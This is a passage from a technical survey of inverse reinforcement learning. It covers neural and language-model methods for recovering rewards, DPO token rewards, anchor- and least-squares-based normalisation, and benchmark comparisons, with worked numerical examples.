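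A restricted reward can fit badly, which at least signals that the model may be wrong. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes a simulated driver who attends to only part of the road scene. The researchers fitted a few reward parameters by maximum likelihood, along with the temperature, the discount factor and a rate of random errors. The best-fitting policy was much noisier than the driver's and sometimes failed to reach the goal.

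One cannot tell from a poor fit alone what caused it, though. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider experts who saw something that the records omit, as a doctor may at the bedside. Such experts can look irrational while acting almost optimally on what they knew at the time. The paper's algorithm estimates how much information might be missing, and the team applied it to navigation tasks, a cancer treatment simulator and intensive-care data.

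The expert's policy may also change during the demonstrations. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier work on modelling people's mistakes assumed a fixed policy. It instead tries to infer the reward of someone who is still learning the task.

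## Neural networks and language models, 2021 to 2026

Rust could solve Harold Zurcher's planning problem again for every trial reward because it had only 90 states. A walking robot's joints can take infinitely many positions, so a neural network has to replace the table of Q values. Solving one planning problem then takes a long training run. To avoid repeating that run, researchers have mainly either fitted Q directly and computed the reward from it afterwards, or improved the policy only slightly between reward updates. Neither method adds information about the expert, so the reward is still not identified.

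### Fitting Q and reading off the reward

Getting Q from R requires solving a fixed-point problem. Getting R from Q takes one line, which is the soft Bellman equation rearranged:

R_Q = Q − γPV, where V(s) = log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)) for λ = 1.

Divyansh Garg and colleagues built *IQ-Learn* (2021) on this rearrangement. They prove that, for a fixed policy, Q-functions and rewards correspond one-to-one. An analyst can therefore search over Q-functions, each of which is already the solution to the planning problem for its own reward.

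Kang writes the quantity to maximise as

E_E[R_Q(s,a)] − (1 − γ) E[V(s₀)] − w E_E[R_Q(s,a)²/4],

where E_E averages over the expert's discounted visits and w is the weight of a penalty. The first two terms measure the fit. Along the expert's paths, V − γPV averages to (1 − γ)V(s₀), because all the later values cancel. The fitting terms therefore equal

E_E[Q(s,a) − V(s)] = E_E[log π_Q(a|s)],

where π_Q is the softmax policy for Q. This is the log-likelihood used in behavioural cloning, with more weight on early decisions.

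Adding any function c(s) to all the Q values in each state also raises V(s) by c(s), so Q − V stays the same, and so do the policy and the fitting terms. The reward changes by c − γPc, which is a shaping term. The penalty is the only part of the objective that changes, so it alone determines which of these rewards is recovered.

This penalty weights each squared reward by how often the expert takes that action in that state, so splitting a state does not affect it. However, the selected reward now depends on where the expert starts, even when the expert's preferences are the same. In the two-state example, suppose the record is unlimited and w shrinks towards zero. If the expert's starting states match its long-run frequencies, five-sevenths in A and two-sevenths in B, the selected reward predicts that it will choose "stay" in A 78% of the time once both actions lead to B. If the expert always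 starts in A, the prediction is 74%.

Small errors in Q can also become large errors in the reward. If rewards are around 1 and γ = 0.99, Q values can be around 100, so a 1% error in Q can be as large as the reward. Zeng and colleagues object that the fitted Q does not strictly satisfy the soft Bellman equation and depends heavily on the original environment, which makes the reward unsuitable for transfer.

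### One policy step, one reward step

Zeng and colleagues' 2022 algorithm keeps a separate network for the reward and repeats four steps:

1. Estimate Q for the current policy and reward, including the entropy bonus.
2. Replace the policy with the softmax of that Q.
3. Draw one trajectory from the expert's record and one from the new policy.
4. Change the reward's parameters so as to raise the expert's discounted total reward relative to the policy's.

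A single policy step can come close to the full solution. In the phone example, if the current policy plugs in the phone half the time in both states, one step gives an 83% chance of plugging in a low phone and a 33% chance of plugging in a charged one. The exact answers are 81% and 32%. The algorithm changes the reward slowly enough for the policy to stay close to the full solution.

The reward step uses the feature-count form of the likelihood gradient, which is exact for Zeng and colleagues' discounted likelihood when data are unlimited. When data are finite and transitions are random, the step follows the gradient of the min-max objective instead.

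Zeng and colleagues prove that, with a step size proportional to 1/√K, two quantities averaged over K rounds are at most of order 1/√K: the largest gap in log-probability between the current policy and the best policy for the current reward, and the squared length of the likelihood's gradient. The proof assumes that the reward varies smoothly with its parameters and that, under any policy, the effect of the starting state fades over time.

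A small gradient means that the parameters are near a stationary point of the likelihood, which may not be a global maximum when the reward is a neural network. It is a global maximum when the reward is linear, but every compatible reward in the class attains the same maximum, so the guarantee doesn't determine which one the algorithm finds.

In a simple case we can work out the answer. Suppose the reward is a table with a separate entry for each state and action, all starting at zero, and the updates are exact. Each update adds a multiple of ρ_E − ρ_π, the difference between the expert's and the policy's discounted visits. Because a shaping term has the same expected discounted total under every policy,

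Σ (ρ_E − ρ_π)(f − γPf) = 0 for every f.

The updates are therefore perpendicular to all shaping terms, so a reward table that starts at zero never gains a shaping component. It ends at the compatible reward with the smallest sum of squares, which is the only one without a shaping component. In the two-state example, this is the reward that predicts 76%, and the algorithm reaches it without a penalty. A table that starts elsewhere keeps its initial shaping component. Neural networks have no such simple rule, so their starting weights and design can influence the reward in ways that are hard to describe.

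### Robot control and transfer

Zeng and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Each method learned from a single expert trajectory, and the scores are average total rewards over six runs. The researchers took IQ-Learn's scores for the ant and the humanoid from its original paper because they could not reproduce them.

| Robot | Cloning | IQ-Learn | f-IRL | Single loop, state-only reward | Single loop, state-action reward | Expert |
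|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 20 | 2,981 | 3,075 | 3,090 | 3,122 | 3,593 |
| Half-cheetah | −2 | 4,176 | 4,376 | 4,473 | 4,087 | 5,098 |
| Walker | −14 | 3,961 | 4,464 | 4,380 | 4,505 | 5,344 |
| Ant | 760 | 4,363 | 4,572 | 4,675 | 4,984 | 5,926 |
| Humanoid | 78 | 5,227 | 5,244 | 5,390 | 5,241 | 5,351 |

On each of the five robots, one of the two single-loop versions has the best score, but neither version beats f-IRL on all five. The better version leads f-IRL by less than 3% on four robots and by 9% on the ant. The lead over cloning is far larger, because a policy cloned from one trajectory is trained on too few situations to recover from its own mistakes.

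The transfer test used the four-legged robot with disabled front legs from the AIRL experiments. A policy trained on the single-loop method's reward scored 188, against 156 for f-IRL, 130 for AIRL, −1 for IQ-Learn and 320 for the true reward. In a second test, the methods learned directly on the disabled robot from the healthy robot's demonstrations. The single-loop method scored 222, f-IRL 189, AIRL −5 and IQ-Learn −12.

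The single-loop reward in both tests depended only on the state. This restriction can remove much of the ambiguity by itself, so the tests do not separate its effect from the algorithm's. It also lets the method learn from demonstrations that do not include actions, because the reward step needs only the expert's states.

### Working from a fixed record

The single-loop algorithm must run its policy in the environment, which may be too dangerous in medicine or on public roads. In *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (2023), Zeng, Li and colleagues replaced the environment with a transition model P̂, learned from recorded transitions that need not come from the expert. A policy can exploit errors in such a model, so they add a caution term U(s,a), which is more negative where the model is less certain. In their experiments, they train several networks that each predict the next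 state with a margin of error, and base U on the largest margin.

For each trial reward, the policy maximises r + U plus the entropy bonus in the learned environment. The algorithm again alternates one policy step with one reward step, and its objective is

L̂ = E_E[Σₜ γᵗ(r + U)] − E[V(s₀)].

This differs from the discounted log-likelihood by at most a constant times the average error in P̂ over the states and actions that the expert visits. The transition model can therefore be inaccurate elsewhere without harming the fit. For a finite problem, the number of transitions required grows with the number of state-action pairs the expert visits times the number of states it visits, divided by the square of the permitted error.

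With enough transitions, the best reward under L̂ has a likelihood within ε of the highest possible. If the reward class contains the expert's reward, this also bounds the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the expert's policy and the fitted one. The guarantee doesn't bound the error in the recovered reward.

The caution term changes which rewards fit. Because the policy depends on r + U, the rewards that reproduce the expert's policy π_E for λ = 1 are

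r = log π_E + f − γP̂f − U.

Suppose the caution term U is −3 for some poorly recorded action. If the reward is unrestricted, the fitted value for that action is 3 higher than it would be without U, which cancels the caution completely. Anyone who later used this reward without U would overrate the action by 3. A smoother or simpler reward can cancel only part of U, so the caution can still affect the policy.

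Zeng and colleagues gave the method 5,000 expert demonstrations and one of three sets of transitions. The medium-expert set best covers the situations the expert encountered. Cloning and the imitation method ValueDICE used only the demonstrations.

| Robot | Offline method, medium | Offline method, medium-replay | Offline method, medium-expert | Cloning | ValueDICE | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
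| Hopper | 2,453 | 3,046 | 3,347 | 2,801 | 3,073 | 3,512 |
| Half-cheetah | 7,641 | 9,237 | 11,231 | 4,472 | 1,125 | 12,175 |
| Walker | 3,989 | 3,995 | 4,201 | 2,329 | 3,191 | 5,384 |

The offline method did best in six of the nine settings but lost to a rival in all three hopper settings. One of the winning rivals was CLARE, which also uses a learned transition model. It scored 3,350 on the hopper with the medium-expert data but stayed below 1,000 on the other two robots. On each robot, the offline method's own score was highest with the medium-expert data, as the theory predicts.

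The researchers also used the reward learned with the medium-expert data to label the medium-replay transitions, then trained new policies on the labeled data. These performed about as well as policies learned from the medium-replay data directly. This shows that the reward can be reused with other data, but it does not test transfer to a changed environment, because the robots and their physics were the same.

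### BiCQL-ML and its claim of a unique reward

Park (2025), in *BiCQL-ML*, dispenses with both the transition model and the explicit policy. The method alternates between a network for Q and a network for the reward. It first fits Q to the current reward by reducing the error in the soft Bellman equation on recorded transitions, with an added penalty

α × average of [V(s) − Q(s,a)].

The penalty, V(s) − Q(s,a), comes from conservative Q-learning, which uses it to lower the Q values of actions missing from the data. For a softmax policy it equals −log π(a|s), so minimizing it also trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions.

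Once Q is fixed, the likelihood does not depend on the reward's parameters, so its gradient with respect to them is zero, as Park acknowledges. Park therefore trains the reward network to predict Q(s,a) − γV(s′), where s′ is the recorded next state. This is IQ-Learn's formula with one observed next state in place of the average over possible next states.

Park proves that the alternation converges to a unique reward, assuming that each round brings any two candidate rewards closer together. The formula for compatible rewards rules out this assumption in general. Park separately assumes that the demonstrations determine the reward's parameters, up to symmetry.

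Suppose the record is unlimited and comes entirely from the expert, and the reward network can represent two compatible rewards. If the algorithm starts at either one, the soft Q for that reward has no Bellman error and gives exactly the expert's policy, so it minimises both parts of the first step. The second step then returns the starting reward, so a round cannot bring the two rewards closer together. Adding a constant to one compatible reward gives another, and most networks can do this by adjusting one number in their output layer.

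In another result, Park states that the expert's action always has the highest Q value. This conflicts with the assumption that the expert follows a softmax policy. For example, the phone's owner leaves a phone with a low battery unplugged 19% of the time, even though plugging it in has the higher Q value.

Park trained new policies on the recovered rewards for four simulated robots. With one expert trajectory, these policies did better than cloning and two other imitation methods on three robots, while ValueDICE did slightly better on the half-cheetah. With ten trajectories, ValueDICE came close on several robots. Park measured only the policies' performance, so these results are not evidence that the reward is unique.

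### A language model as a softmax policy

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token. The transition is deterministic because the next state is the old text with the new token added at the end. The model computes a score, called a logit, for each possible next token, and the softmax of the logits gives the tokens' probabilities.

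Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a large body of text, and often train it further on good responses people have written. Both stages maximise Σ log π(a|s) over the recorded tokens, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) classifies both as behavioural cloning. If we assume the writers are softmax planners, this training is also the first half of reward recovery, because it estimates their policy and the model's logits can serve as Q values.

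Suppose there is no discounting, and the value is zero once the response ends. Because transitions are deterministic, PV is just V at the next state, so the soft Bellman equation gives

R(sₜ,aₜ) = Q(sₜ,aₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁) = λ log π(aₜ|sₜ) + V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁).

When we add this up over a response, every intermediate V appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only V at the prompt s₁ remains:

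Σₜ R(sₜ,aₜ) = λ Σₜ log π(aₜ|sₜ) + V(s₁).

Rearranging,

log P(response | prompt) = [total reward − V(prompt)] / λ.

V(prompt) is the same for every response to a given prompt, so the difference in total reward between two responses to the same prompt is λ times the difference in their log-probabilities under every compatible reward. We cannot compare the total rewards of responses to different prompts, because V(prompt) is unknown.

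The rewards of individual tokens remain undetermined. Suppose λ = 1 and a writer answers a question with "Yes" 60% of the time and "No" 40% of the time. The writer then adds an exclamation mark 10% of the time after "Yes" and 50% of the time after "No", and otherwise adds a full stop. The response "Yes!" has probability 0.06 and "No!" has probability 0.20, so the total reward of "No!" is higher by log(0.20/0.06) = 1.20.

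With f = 0 everywhere, the rewards in "Yes!" are −0.51 for "Yes" and −2.30 for the exclamation mark. If we set f = 3 for the text that ends in "Yes", they become −3.51 and 0.70. The total is −2.81 either way, but under the second set of rewards the writer dislikes writing "Yes" and enjoys writing the exclamation mark.

This ambiguity does less harm for language models than for robots, because adding a token always has the same effect on the text. Training on any compatible reward therefore produces the same policy, even at a new temperature. Conversations are an exception because the next state includes the user's reply, which is random and may change with the audience, so the intermediate values cancel only on average.

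### Rewards from models trained on preferences

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, worked out the token-level equations for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses where a person has marked the better one. The method assumes that the log-odds of preferring one response equal the difference in total reward. It also assumes that the trained model π maximises reward minus β times its divergence from an earlier model, π_ref. The token rewards then satisfy

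R(sₜ,aₜ) = β log[π(aₜ|sₜ)/π_ref(aₜ|sₜ)] + V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁).

The V terms cancel over a response as before, and V(prompt) cancels between the two responses in a pair. Human preferences between whole responses therefore leave the token rewards undetermined in the same way that demonstrations do. Rafailov and colleagues attribute this to the logits, because adding the same amount to every logit after a given text does not change the probabilities.

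In one example, a false salary and a false job level were inserted into a correct summary of a post about a job offer. The token scores β log(π/π_ref) identified both errors. Each score is an advantage, which measures how much choosing that token improves or worsens the expected outcome relative to π_ref. Advantages are the same for all reward functions compatible with the policy, so the scores can locate a mistake even though the token's reward remains unknown.

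The average of these scores over the earlier model's responses is −β times a Kullback-Leibler divergence, so it cannot be positive. Developers often train the earlier model on the preferred responses first. Further training then lowers the scores of those responses while widening their margin over the rejected ones.

Rafailov and colleagues also show that searching for the response with the highest total reward, including the term for staying close to π_ref, is the same as searching for the response to which the trained model assigns the highest probability. They tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, using a model with 2.8 billion parameters and GPT-4 as the judge on 256 prompts. Keeping the five most probable partial summaries at each step, instead of one, raised the model's win rate against the human-preferred summaries by 10–15%. With more than five, the summaries became very long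 and the win rate fell, so the reward implied by the model was a useful guide only near its usual responses.

### Rewards from models trained on text

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, apply the same idea to models trained only to predict text. They treat the logits as Q values, compute the reward R = Q − V(next state), and rank responses by total reward. As derived above, this amounts to ranking responses to the same prompt by log-probability.

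Even perfect knowledge of the expert's policy would not reveal the true reward, so the paper analyses comparisons between responses instead. If the model's log-probabilities are within ε of the expert's for every token, the predicted chance that one response beats another is off by at most λHε/2, where H is the number of tokens. This bound is weak for long responses. With λ = 1, H = 500 and ε = 0.01, it is 2.5, which is uninformative because two probabilities can differ by at most 1.

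They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to test the ranking on RM-Bench, a set of paired responses in which one is known to be better. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly; random guessing would score 50%. The generative verifier prompts the same model to judge whether an answer is correct and uses the probability of "Yes" as the answer's score.

| Method | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Hard pairs | Average |
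|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the response | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 49.4 | 70.2 |
| Generative verifier | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 57.8 | 64.6 |
| Best trained reward model, by average | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |

Log-probability matched the best trained reward model on average, without any preference data of its own. Its average was that high because of the chat questions. It did little better than chance on code and no better than chance on the hard pairs.

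The ranking also depends heavily on the instructions that precede the text. On pairs of academic answers, the model agreed with the labelled preferences 77% of the time with academic instructions and 32% of the time with instructions for literature and art. The score is therefore adaptable, but the model has a different reward for each set of instructions, and someone has to decide which set to use.

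Li and colleagues then used a fixed copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B to compute the reward and trained the same model to maximise it. Its average score on five mathematics tests rose from 33.0 to 38.8. The largest gain was on Minerva, from 12.1 to 22.8, and the smallest was on AIME 2024, from 19.0 to 20.4.

This training adds no outside information about which answers are right. Since the total reward is the log-probability plus a constant, a model that maximised it exactly would always give the response to which the original model assigned the highest probability. The gain therefore comes from concentrating on likely responses. In Li and colleagues' example, the original model drifts into nonsense and Python code, while the trained one gives a short, clear solution. They note that repeating the procedure would not help, because the new model is already optimal for its own reward.

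They also prove that the shortfall from the expert grows at most in proportion to H² for the original model and to H for the trained one. These are upper limits, so the trained model is not necessarily better in any particular case.

In *Beyond Imitation* (2025), Li, Vu and colleagues show that fine-tuning on demonstrations is a special case of inverse Q-learning. They measure each token's reward relative to a baseline and use these rewards to train the fine-tuned model further, which improves its performance in instruction-following tests.

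*LC-ERD* (2026) makes the stronger claim, in its appendix, that the reward computed from the logits is the unique reward of minimal norm, so the ambiguity effectively disappears. The "Yes!" example is a counterexample. Logits equal to the log-probabilities reproduce the writer's policy exactly and give rewards of −0.51 for "Yes" and −0.92 for "No". Raising both logits by 0.7 leaves the policy unchanged but gives rewards of 0.19 and −0.22, which have a smaller norm. Next-token training does not favour either set of logits. Even if it did find the reward of minimal norm, that would be a choice among compatible rewards, as with any other penalty.

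Treating logits as Q values also makes training difficult. *ShiQ*, a 2025 method for fine-tuning language models, is motivated by the observation that ordinary Q-learning updates do not work well when applied directly to logits.

### Do people write like softmax planners?

Rafailov and colleagues note that every language model is the optimal soft Q-function for some reward, so a model's success at predicting text is no evidence that the writers were softmax planners. The test of that assumption is whether the reward matches what the writers want, and there are good reasons to doubt that it does for text from the internet.

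A language model's training text comes from many people, so the reward recovered from the model may not describe any one of them. Suppose half the writers on a forum always recommend one football club and the other half always recommend its rival. A model trained on the forum gives each club a probability of 50%, so the recovered reward describes a writer who doesn't care which club to recommend, although nobody on the forum is like that.

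Frequency is also a poor measure of quality. Li and colleagues observe in *Generalist Reward Models* that responses common in the training data get higher rewards. If 80% of writers repeat an error and 20% correct it, the error gets a reward 1.39 higher than the correction when λ = 1. They warn that training on such a reward could amplify false or harmful patterns, and suggest periodically correcting the reward with human feedback or fixed rules.

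The fitted reward also depends on how many ways an answer is worded, which resembles the red bus–blue bus problem. Suppose writers give the true answer 90% of the time, spread evenly over a thousand wordings, and the false answer 10% of the time, always in the same words. Each wording of the true answer then has probability 0.0009 and the false answer has probability 0.1, so the false answer gets a reward 4.7 higher than any wording of the true one.

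Finally, people often decide what to say before they start writing, and that intention affects every token in a paragraph. Because the text so far reveals the intention only in part, its lasting influence violates Rust's assumption of independent shocks, as a lasting hidden fault in one of Zurcher's buses would.

The assumption is more plausible when the responses come from trained writers who follow the same instructions, because their aims are more alike. Even then, the recovered reward describes what those writers tended to produce, which may differ from what the readers wanted.

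## Estimating the policy first, then solving for the reward, 2012 to 2026

Searching over rewards takes a lot of computation, because each trial reward requires solving a planning problem, exactly or approximately. Even a perfect fit to the policy does not limit the error in the reward, because adding a shaping term to the reward leaves the likelihood unchanged.

The formula for compatible rewards, R = λ log π + f − γPf, gives a more direct way to recover a reward. An analyst can estimate π by behavioural cloning, adopt a rule that determines f, and compute R. If the reward is unrestricted, this fits the data as well as maximum-likelihood fitting of R, because cloning already reaches the highest possible likelihood. The methods below differ mainly in how they choose f. From here on, λ = 1.

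### Classification with the expert's feature counts

An early version of this idea assumed an expert who always takes the best action. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features with weights θ. If the expert takes action a in state s and then carries on as usual, the expected discounted total reward is θ·μ(s,a), where μ(s,a) holds the expected discounted feature counts. As in Hotz and Miller's shortcut, the analyst needs to estimate these counts only once. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification* (Klein, Geist and colleagues, 2012) trains a classifier that predicts the expert's action as the one with the highest score θ·μ(s,a). The weights the classifier learns are also the reward weights.

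If the classifier is right in every state, the expert could not gain by changing any single action and then carrying on as usual. A policy with this property is optimal, so θ explains the behaviour, and the analyst has found it without solving a planning problem. For example, suppose plugging in a phone has reward −1, leaving a low phone has an unknown reward r, and the owner always plugs in a low phone and never a charged one. On a low evening, plugging in leads to an expected 1.2 discounted plug-ins, including this one, while leaving the phone leads to 0.6 and one day with a dying phone. The classifier is right if −1.2 > −0.6 + r, or r < −0.6, which is the same threshold we got by solving the planning problem in the first section.

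Estimating μ for actions that the expert never takes is harder. Klein and colleagues use a heuristic that needs only the expert's trajectories, and demonstrate it on a car-driving simulator. In *A Cascaded Supervised Learning Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Klein et al. (2013) use a standard classifier to score the actions, then a standard regression to turn the scores into a reward. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, this extension handles unknown transition probabilities.

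Like other methods that assume a perfect expert, neither one can tell how much better one action is than another.

### A classifier and repeated regressions

For a softmax expert, log π is itself a compatible reward, the one with f = 0. GenPQR, the method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, converts it into a reward that satisfies a chosen normalisation. The analyst must know the average reward g(s) in each state under some reference probabilities ν(a|s). An anchor action is the special case in which ν puts all its weight on one action. The method has three steps:

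1. Train a classifier to predict the expert's action from the state, and let û(s,a) be the logarithm of the predicted probability.
2. Solve W(s,a) = û(s,a) − g(s) + γPW_ν(s,a), where W_ν(s) = Σₐ ν(a|s)W(s,a).
3. Return R̂(s,a) = W(s,a) − W_ν(s) + g(s).

The equation in step 2 gives the value of following ν when the reward is û − g. It is linear, with no maximum and no logarithm of a sum.

To check the result, suppose the classifier is exact and let f = −W_ν. Step 2 becomes W = log π − g − γPf. Substituting this into step 3 gives R̂ = log π + f − γPf, which is a compatible reward. Averaging R̂ over ν gives g(s), so R̂ also satisfies the normalisation.

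If the transition probabilities are unknown, repeated regression can solve step 2. The analyst starts with W = 0. For each recorded state s, action a and next state s′, the analyst uses the current W to compute a target û(s,a) − g(s) + γW_ν(s′), then regresses these targets on (s,a) to get the next W. The regression estimates the average target for each state and action, so it averages over next states without needing a transition model. In the two-state example with "stay" as the anchor, the reward for moving from A is −1.39 after the first pass, then −1.62, −1.74 and −1.80, converging to −1.86.

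Any method that yields a policy, including adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, can replace the classifier in step 1. An analyst who changes the normalisation only has to repeat steps 2 and 3.

### How policy errors reach the reward

Because the normalised reward is an explicit function of log π, an error in the policy now implies a limit on the error in the reward:

error in R ≤ √C × { regression error + [1 + γ√D/(1 − γ)] × error in log π }.

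All three errors are root-mean-square averages over the expert's behaviour. C is the largest ratio of ν(a|s) to π(a|s). D is C times two more ratios, each at least 1, which measure how well the recorded states match those that someone following ν would visit.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and the expert takes the anchor action only 4% of the time in some state. Then C = 25 and D is at least 25, so the bound allows an error in log π to grow at least 230-fold. If ν is the expert's policy and the record reflects its long-run behaviour, C and D both equal 1, and the factor is 10. The best normalisation for accuracy therefore fixes the expert's average reward in each state, but an analyst is more likely to know the reward of a single action, such as doing nothing.

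The regression error is small only if the functions the analyst fits can at least approximately represent the target at every pass, not just the final W.

### Tests against an earlier anchor method

GenPQR extends DeepPQR, a 2020 method by Sinong Geng and colleagues. Both start from an estimated policy, but DeepPQR learns the anchor's value only from transitions in which the expert took the anchor action, while GenPQR uses every transition. DeepPQR also needs a further regression to obtain the reward.

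*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* compares the two methods on simulated problems with five state variables, five actions, γ = 0.9 and an anchor whose true reward is zero. Both methods use the same estimated policy. The table shows averages over 100 runs.

| Trajectories | Share of anchor actions | Squared error, DeepPQR | Squared error, GenPQR |
|---|---|---|---|
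| 200 | 16% | 2.60 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 16% | 1.48 | 0.76 |
| 2,500 | 25% | 0.70 | 0.60 |

GenPQR's advantage is largest when anchor actions are scarce. With 40 actions instead of five, DeepPQR's error rose above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

A further comparison used 1,000 trajectories and a more common anchor action. With a cloned policy, GenPQR had an error of 0.37, and its reward had a correlation of 0.81 with the true one. With a policy from adversarial training, its error was 0.63. Using log π directly as the reward gave an error of 3.40, although this reward reproduces the estimated policy exactly. The true reward satisfied the normalisation in all of these tests, so they measure how accurately the methods estimate a reward when the normalisation is correct.

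One experiment replaced the convention with a second sample of data, which listed states and noisy measurements of the reward but not the actions. If the same expert produced both this sample and the record of behaviour, the average measurement in a state estimates Σₐ π(a|s)R(s,a), which is the g(s) that GenPQR requires when ν is the expert's policy. With 20 actions and 5,000 trajectories in the second sample, the error was 0.21, compared with 0.44 for GenPQR with the anchor. With only 100 trajectories, the second sample gave no advantage.

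A hospital might have such a sample if it recorded patients' outcomes but not their treatments. The measurements would have to capture what the doctors care about, in the model's units. If the measurements were in dollars, the analyst would also have to know the dollar value of λ.

### One objective for the policy and the values

Kang, Yoganarasimhan and colleagues fit the policy and the values together in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025), a method Kang explains in the lecture note. The analyst fits a function Q by minimising the sum of two terms. The first is the average of −log π_Q(a|s), which determines the differences in Q between actions in the same state. The second is the squared error in the soft Bellman equation whenever the expert takes the anchor action, whose reward is known. This term determines the level of Q in each state. With unlimited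 data and a flexible enough Q, both terms are smallest at the true Q, so there is no trade-off between them.

The Bellman error contains PV, an average over next states, but each recorded transition shows only one next state s′. Putting V(s′) in place of PV gives the right answer on average before squaring, but not after it:

E[(R + γV(s′) − Q)²] = (R + γPV − Q)² + γ² Var(V(s′)).

The variance term also depends on Q, because V does. Minimising the left side therefore favours values that differ too little between possible next states.

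Suppose we know the phone owner's policy exactly, along with the rewards of 0 for leaving a charged phone and −1 for plugging in a low one. If we weight states and actions by the owner's long-run frequencies, minimising the uncorrected squares gives V(charged) = 0.26 and V(low) = −0.58, while the true values are 0.29 and −0.65. The estimated gap between a charged and a low phone is therefore 0.84 instead of 0.94, and a longer record would not correct it. GenPQR avoids this bias because each regression takes its targets from the previous W, so the variance of the targets is the same for every candidate for the next W.

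The correction works because the variance of V(s′), given the current state and action, is the smallest mean squared error that any prediction of V(s′) from them can achieve. The analyst trains a second function ζ(s,a) to make this prediction and subtracts γ²(V(s′) − ζ(s,a))² from the squared Bellman error. Once trained, ζ estimates PV, so R = Q − γζ gives the reward for every state and action in the record without a model of the transitions. The resulting algorithm, GLADIUS, alternates between improving ζ and improving Q. If transitions are deterministic, the variance is zero and the correction is unnecessary.

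Kang gives conditions under which gradient descent cannot get stuck short of the best fit, even though the objective is not convex. These conditions require at least as many parameters as distinct state-action pairs in the record, which holds for a table of values and can hold for a very wide network. If a further identification condition also holds, the sampling part of the error in Q falls as 1/√N.

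With continuous states, that much flexibility can undo the correction. If each state-action pair occurs only once, ζ can exactly match V at the single observed next state, which makes the subtracted term zero and brings back the bias. ζ therefore needs some smoothing, for instance by stopping its training early.

### The reward with the smallest mean square

An analyst with no trustworthy anchor still has to settle f. Belomestny and colleagues choose the f that makes the mean squared reward as small as possible under ρ, the expert's long-run frequencies of states and actions. In the two-state example, the expert spends 4/7 of its time staying in A and 1/7 on each of the other three state-action pairs. We therefore minimise

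4R(A, stay)² + R(A, move)² + R(B, stay)² + R(B, move)²

over all compatible rewards. The solution has f(A) = 1.18 and f(B) = 0.94. The rewards are 0.37 for staying in A, −0.90 for moving from A, −0.22 for staying in B and −0.34 for moving from B. IQ-Learn's vanishing penalty selects the same reward when the starting states match the long-run frequencies, so the prediction for the changed environment is again 78%.

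The rule has a geometric meaning. If we measure the distance between two rewards by their root-mean-square difference under ρ, the shaping terms form a flat subspace. The least-squares reward is what remains of log π after we subtract its perpendicular projection onto that subspace. It is therefore perpendicular to every shaping term:

E_ρ[R(s,a) × (f(s) − γPf(s,a))] = 0 for every f.

When f is constant, this equation implies that the expert's average reward is zero. When f is 1 in one state and 0 elsewhere, it implies that the average reward in that state is γ times the average reward on the steps that lead to it. In the example, the average reward is 0.22 on the steps that lead to A and 0.11 in A. There is no reason to expect a real expert's preferences to satisfy the equation.

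### Stability and its limits

The least-squares convention is useful because a perpendicular projection never lengthens a vector. If the estimate of log π has a root-mean-square error of ε, the exact least-squares reward therefore has an error of at most ε, whatever the discount factor.

Suppose γ = 0.99 in the two-state example, and the cloned policy stays in A 75% of the time instead of 80%. The error in log π is 0.097, so the least-squares reward is off by at most 0.097. If the analyst uses staying as the anchor, the same cloning error changes the estimated reward for moving from B from 46.5 to 40.1, because staying in A always leads back to A and a small error in log π(stay|A) accumulates over about a hundred effective steps.

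Least squares has the smaller error because the two rules have different targets and its target is easier to estimate, not because it extracts more information about the expert. An analyst who believes the anchor holds and converts the least-squares reward to satisfy it has to solve the anchor's equation, which brings back the larger error.

Belomestny and colleagues also work out how much data is needed to estimate the exact reward. If the expert's Q has smoothness β (roughly, the number of derivatives it has) and the state has d dimensions, the squared error falls as N^(−2β/(d+2β)), apart from logarithmic factors. With β = 2, halving the error takes about eight times as much data when the state has two dimensions and 128 times as much when it has ten. The bound is also proportional to a power of the time it takes for the expert's state to become nearly independent of its starting point,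 because successive observations share much of their information.

They prove that no estimator can achieve a better exponent, even if it is given f. The difficulty is therefore in learning the policy. Strictly, this lower bound applies to rewards with a fixed f, whereas the least-squares reward has an f that changes with the policy.

Computing the projection requires P and ρ, which the analyst usually does not know. Belomestny and colleagues therefore approximate functions of the state by combinations of a limited number of basis functions, such as polynomials or splines. The equations for the coefficients contain a product of two averages over next states. Estimating this product from one observed next state gives a biased result, for the same reason that squaring a one-sample error does. Their algorithm therefore keeps a separate running estimate of the averages. Each recorded transition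 updates both this estimate and the coefficients of f, with the coefficients changing more slowly.

The guarantee for this practical version is much weaker. It requires a second, independent record of the expert's behavior, and one term in the bound contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁴, which is 100 million for γ = 0.99. The bound may be very pessimistic, but the computable estimator lacks the stability of the exact projection.

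### Questions that do not need a normalisation

If the transition probabilities and the discount factor stay the same, all compatible rewards give the same differences in value between policies, because a shaping term adds the same amount to every policy's value. An analyst can therefore compute these differences using log π from the cloned policy as the reward.

In the two-state example, starting from A with f = 0, a policy that always stays in A has a discounted reward of −0.45, and the expert's policy has −1.05. With f(A) = 4 and f(B) = 0, the discounted rewards are 3.55 and 2.95. Always staying in A is better by 0.60 in both cases.

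If we include the entropy bonus, the comparison has an even simpler form. For any policy η,

Σₐ η(a|s) log π(a|s) + H(η(·|s)) = −KL(η(·|s) ‖ π(·|s)).

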